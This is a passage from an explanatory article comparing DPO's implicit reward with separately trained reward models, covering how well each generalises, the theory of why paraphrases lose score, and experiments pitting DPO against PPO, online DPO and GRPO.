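Two further tests with Gemma-2B each changed one thing. In one, the scorers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but two Llama-3-8B models wrote new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse in both. Across all five shifted settings (the three training datasets and these two tests), Lin and colleagues found that it fell short by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

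The implicit reward's shortfall is small compared with what both scorers lost on unfamiliar data, about 10 points for the reward model and 13 for the implicit reward. Nor did the implicit reward always trail. When Gemma-2B was trained on the Arena data, the implicit reward was about a point better on two of the other datasets. It also averaged 60.1 per cent on RewardBench, against 56.3 for the reward model, with its largest lead on reasoning. After training on either of the other datasets, the reward model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

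### How one training step changes an unseen response's score

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the gap. (Razin also led the earlier study of likelihood displacement, and Lin led the comparison above.) They work out how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of a response that isn't in the data. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the network's internal states fixed, so only the output layer learns.

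For a reward model, the score of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta \, g \; h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big( h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r) \big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the usual weight $\sigma(r(x, y_r) - r(x, y_c))$, and $h$ is the internal state at the end of the response. The score rises if the unseen response's state lines up better with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's. The words in the response matter only through that state.

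In the toy network from the section on scoring models, the chosen response had the state $(1, 2)$ and the rejected one had $(2, 1)$. One step raised the chosen response's score by 0.30. A paraphrase with the state $(1.1, 1.9)$ would gain 0.24 from the same step, even if it shared no words with the chosen response. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar internal states, so a reward model can often apply a learned preference to new wording.

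The implicit reward works differently because a policy's output layer has a separate row of weights for each token. If a prompt has one-token answers, with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected, a DPO step raises the output for "Yes" and lowers the output for "No" but leaves the outputs for "Sure" and "Never" alone. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" still change, because all the probabilities have to add up to 1, but their log-probabilities change by the same amount. Training therefore never raises the implicit reward of "Sure" relative to that of "Never", however long it continues.

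Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed internal states and one-token training responses. In that setting, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, counting a tie as half right. One direction in the internal states separates the chosen training responses from the rejected ones by the widest margin, and a reward model trained on the same data eventually ranks correctly every pair that this direction ranks correctly. The reward model can also fail if the states are badly organised.

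### Why a paraphrase can lose score

With longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. For a small step, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta \, g \, \beta^2 \left[ \sum_{k, l} \rho_{kl}(y_c) \, \bar h_k \cdot h_l(y_c) - \sum_{k, l} \rho_{kl}(y_r) \, \bar h_k \cdot h_l(y_r) \right]$$

Here $k$ runs over the tokens of the unseen response and $l$ over those of the training response. $\bar h_k$ and $h_l$ are the internal states from which the model predicts those tokens. This looks like a longer version of the reward model's formula, except for the coefficient $\rho$, which depends on the tokens themselves:

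$$\rho_{kl}(y) = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) \, \pi(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability the model assigns to each token at the other token's position, and the last measures how similar the model's predictions are at the two positions.

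Suppose that at both positions the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and one other token 0.2. If the chosen response has "yes" and an unseen response also has "yes", $\rho$ is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38$. If the unseen response has "certainly" instead, $\rho$ is $0 - 0.3 - 0.5 + 0.38 = -0.42$. When the internal states at the two positions are similar, this part of the step therefore lowers the score of the response with "certainly", although it means the same thing, and this competition for probability is stronger between words that are more interchangeable.

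DPO's objective subtracts the rejected response's term, so training pushes down that response's probability relative to the chosen one. Because probabilities must sum to one, pushing down "no" can raise "nope". A reward model's scores have no such constraint, so lowering one doesn't require another to rise.

### Tests with reworded answers

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained scorers from four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, this time adjusting all the weights. They tested the scorers on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

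| Responses | Prompts | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.00 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of about 0.02 is far worse than guessing. The trained implicit reward scored disagreement higher when the wording changed, as expected from the negative coefficients. Raising or lowering $\beta$ and the learning rate gave similar results.

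This is an extreme case, because the models saw only four phrasings of each answer and went through the data 50 times. A real dataset contains many ways of expressing agreement, so fewer words go unseen and lose probability.

### Chat, mathematics and code

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained scorers from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They tested the scorers under two kinds of change:

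- In a token-level shift, the content is similar to the training data but the wording is different. For the chat scorers, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. For the mathematics scorers, the researchers used RewardBench's mathematics pairs.
- In a domain shift, the subject changes. The chat scorers judged mathematics and code, while the mathematics scorers judged chat and code.

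The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 |

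The reward model did better on both token-level tests, as the theory predicts. But after training on chat, the implicit reward scored 10 points higher at judging mathematics and code. Most of this lead came from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit reward scored 0.737 and the reward model 0.513. Changing the training data can reverse this ranking. After training on RewardMATH, the reward model scored 0.988 on the same pairs and the implicit reward 0.515.

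The near-tie in the last row is an average of very different results. The implicit reward did much better than the reward model on code (0.740 against 0.604). The reward model was slightly ahead on the four chat tests, but both scored below 0.5, so neither had learned anything useful about chat. Dependence on exact tokens explains why the implicit reward lost on some tests but not why it won on others, which Razin and colleagues leave to future work.

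The two studies' results differ on familiar data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the implicit reward trailed the separate reward model by 11 points in this study but by at most 2.7 in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The amount of training data may explain much of this difference, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, compared with 2,000 in this study. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, the reward model's advantage also appeared as the number of pairs fell. A larger training set also contains more of the wordings used in the test.

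### Other explanations for the gap

The reference policy did not explain why the implicit reward was fragile in the one setting where Razin and colleagues tested this, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, which a reward model doesn't do. When they used the policy's log-probability alone as the score, they found the same pattern. In the same setting, they also tried a reward model that averages the internal states of all the response's tokens instead of using only the last token's, and it behaved much like the ordinary reward model.

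Another test supports the token-based explanation. The researchers trained a scorer that reads a question and an answer, is asked whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This score is also a token probability, but for a verdict rather than for the words of the answer. On reworded and translated UltraFeedback responses, the scorer achieved 0.666, almost identical to the ordinary reward model.

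Another explanation is that DPO's task is harder. A reward model only has to distinguish good responses from bad ones, while a DPO policy also has to generate good ones, and for many problems checking a solution is easier than finding it. If accurate scoring depended on the ability to generate good responses, DPO's implicit reward should be less accurate than a separate reward model on these problems.

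The implicit reward measures only how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives all the correct answers to a problem a combined probability of one in a million. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e \approx 2.72$ and shrinks the others slightly to keep the total at 1, every correct answer has an implicit reward $\beta$ higher than every incorrect one. The policy then ranks all pairs perfectly, yet it would still write a correct answer less than three times in a million attempts. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that an implicit reward margin of $\delta$ requires the probability of a correct answer to grow by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

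They also showed this in practice with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, each with one valid and one invalid route through a network of 10 points. On 200 new pairs, the reward model scored 0.980 and the implicit reward 0.993. When the DPO policy generated its own route for each network, none were valid.

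This is strong evidence against the idea that the implicit reward scores badly because writing is hard. The difficulty of writing still matters for DPO, since a developer who wanted valid routes couldn't use this policy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between writing and checking may help explain why chatbots trained with RLHF and DPO differ in quality.

### Score gaps as a training signal

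Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the score difference, which matters once a policy trains on the scores. If a scorer gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's responses, reinforcement learning has little signal about which ones to reinforce. Razin and colleagues therefore also measured the average difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores so that the scale wouldn't matter.

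Reward models had the larger difference in every row of the accuracy table. On held-out RewardMATH pairs, where the two scorers were equally accurate, the difference was 1.60 for the reward model and 1.38 for DPO's implicit reward. This suggests that a reward model may be better for training policies even when it ranks pairs no more accurately, but the researchers didn't train any policies to check.

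### The first comparisons of trained policies

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO at summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, with each method and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the output is least random and PPO did best. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the model before fine-tuning, while DPO's were much more stable.

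People also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, choosing them 58 per cent of the time in a comparison with 272 respondents. DPO kept its advantage on news articles, which neither method had trained on, winning 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries against 26 per cent for PPO. PPO did worse even though it had used extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO can't use.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. An automatic sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method earned at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. PPO's lower results in that test must therefore have come from the reinforcement learning, not from errors in the reward scores.

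The evidence on dialogue was thinner. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't get it to beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B. As a substitute for PPO, they generated 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better.

These experiments showed that DPO could match the PPO implementations of the time on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They couldn't show how it would compare with a well-tuned PPO, and later researchers found that tuning mattered. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xu, Fu and colleagues in which PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when PPO used normalised advantages (estimates of how much better an output did than expected), large batches and a slowly updated reference model. PPO also beat DPO on Reddit summaries in Song and colleagues'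 experiment, described earlier.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A standard RLHF pipeline differs from DPO in several ways. It has a separate reward model, it trains on responses that the policy has just generated, and it can use prompts for which nobody has compared responses. If the pipeline outperforms DPO, any of these differences could be the reason.

*DDO-RM* (2026) trains a reward model first, then uses its scores to improve the policy. The main benchmark compares this method with DPO, but the paper notes that the two don't have equal information because DPO has no explicit reward model. It recommends PPO as the fairer comparison, with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

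A reward model trained only on the pairs used for DPO adds no new human judgments, though it may generalise better from those pairs. One trained on a larger dataset adds information about preferences absent from DPO's training data.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) starts both the policy and the explicit preference model from Pythia-2.8B, so that the preference model has no size advantage over the policy. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model serves as the true reward.

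One of the methods in that comparison, d-DPO, combines the two approaches. It first trains a reward model on the pairs, then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards matches the difference in the reward model's scores:

$$\Big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_r) - \big[ r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r) \big] \Big)^2$$

If the reward model scores the warm answer to the panicking presenter 1.5 points above the brisk one, the policy's implicit rewards should also differ by 1.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, this means the policy's log-probability gap between the two answers should be 15 larger than the reference model's, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. Like IPO, the method has a finite target, but the target for each pair depends on the difference between the reward model's scores.

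### Fresh responses with two different judges

Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the scorer on the final chatbot. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had it write eight responses to each of a new set of prompts. A scorer picked the best and worst of the eight as a new preference pair, and the policy trained on these pairs with DPO before the cycle repeated. In one version the scorer was a separate reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and in the other it was the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent:

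| Scorer | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

The DPO policy improved by 1 point when it judged its own responses and by 3.8 points when the reward model judged them. Both versions used fresh responses and the same training loss, so most of the 3.8-point improvement came from the reward model's better labels. Because the prompts were new and the policy kept changing, both scorers were judging responses unlike their training data, and the reward model was more accurate on such data in the accuracy tests. This result covers one small model on one benchmark, and the win rates have no error bars.

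To compare reinforcement learning with DPO on equal terms, Shi and colleagues used online DPO, which also generates fresh responses. They trained GPT-2 Large on prompts from a safety dataset and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When reinforcement learning used the true reward, it did better than online DPO, and its lead grew as the researchers scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4.

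They then weakened one component at a time, either freezing the first half of the policy's layers or training only the reward model's last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning did better when the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, as their theory (described earlier) predicted. Both weaknesses were artificial, however, and the study used a pairwise policy-gradient method instead of PPO.

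### Reinforcement learning and DPO on mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) is a larger comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It tests DPO and many of its variants against online reinforcement learning, including SGRPO, a version of GRPO. In GRPO, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

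The ranking of the methods depended on model size. With 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO solved 32.5 per cent of the problems, slightly fewer than the best methods that train on fixed data, and cost 46 times as much. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0 per cent, compared with 54.4 for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8 for ordinary DPO. The paper's explanation is that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from, and wrote more of them as it improved, which gave it better training data.

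This result is stronger evidence for training on fresh responses than for using a separate reward model. In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, a policy can learn a great deal from its own correct answers, and fixed pairs don't improve as the policy does. Chat has no such test of correctness, so the result may not apply to it.

Changing the DPO loss made much less difference. The researchers tested 20 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. Only SimPO showed a statistically significant difference from ordinary DPO, and it was worse. But at 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the most accurate method that used fixed data, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

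The gains were also mostly limited to the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.47 points apart on the average of three general reasoning tests, where none of them scored far from the base model.

### How developers combine the two

Developers often use a reward model and DPO in the same pipeline. Razin and colleagues list labelling pairs for methods like DPO among the standard uses of reward models, and cite Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B as an example. They also cite the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 reports for using reward models to filter data. In such a pipeline, the reward model supplies the judgments and DPO replaces the reinforcement learning, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

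All three reports date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what developers prefer now. A reward model is also not always necessary. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 pairs described earlier each consist of a response from a large model and one from a much smaller model, so developers could use the source of a response in place of a judgment of its quality.

The main reason to choose DPO for tasks where each attempt takes a long time is that reinforcement learning would require the model to repeat such tasks throughout training. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a system that works through many steps to answer a question. Before DPO began, the developers had a fine-tuned model make several attempts at each task and scored them. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task, and discarded pairs with tied scores. This left about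 21,000 pairs for DPO, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

The developers collected these pairs only once, so as the policy changed, the data could no longer show which of the policy's new responses were good.
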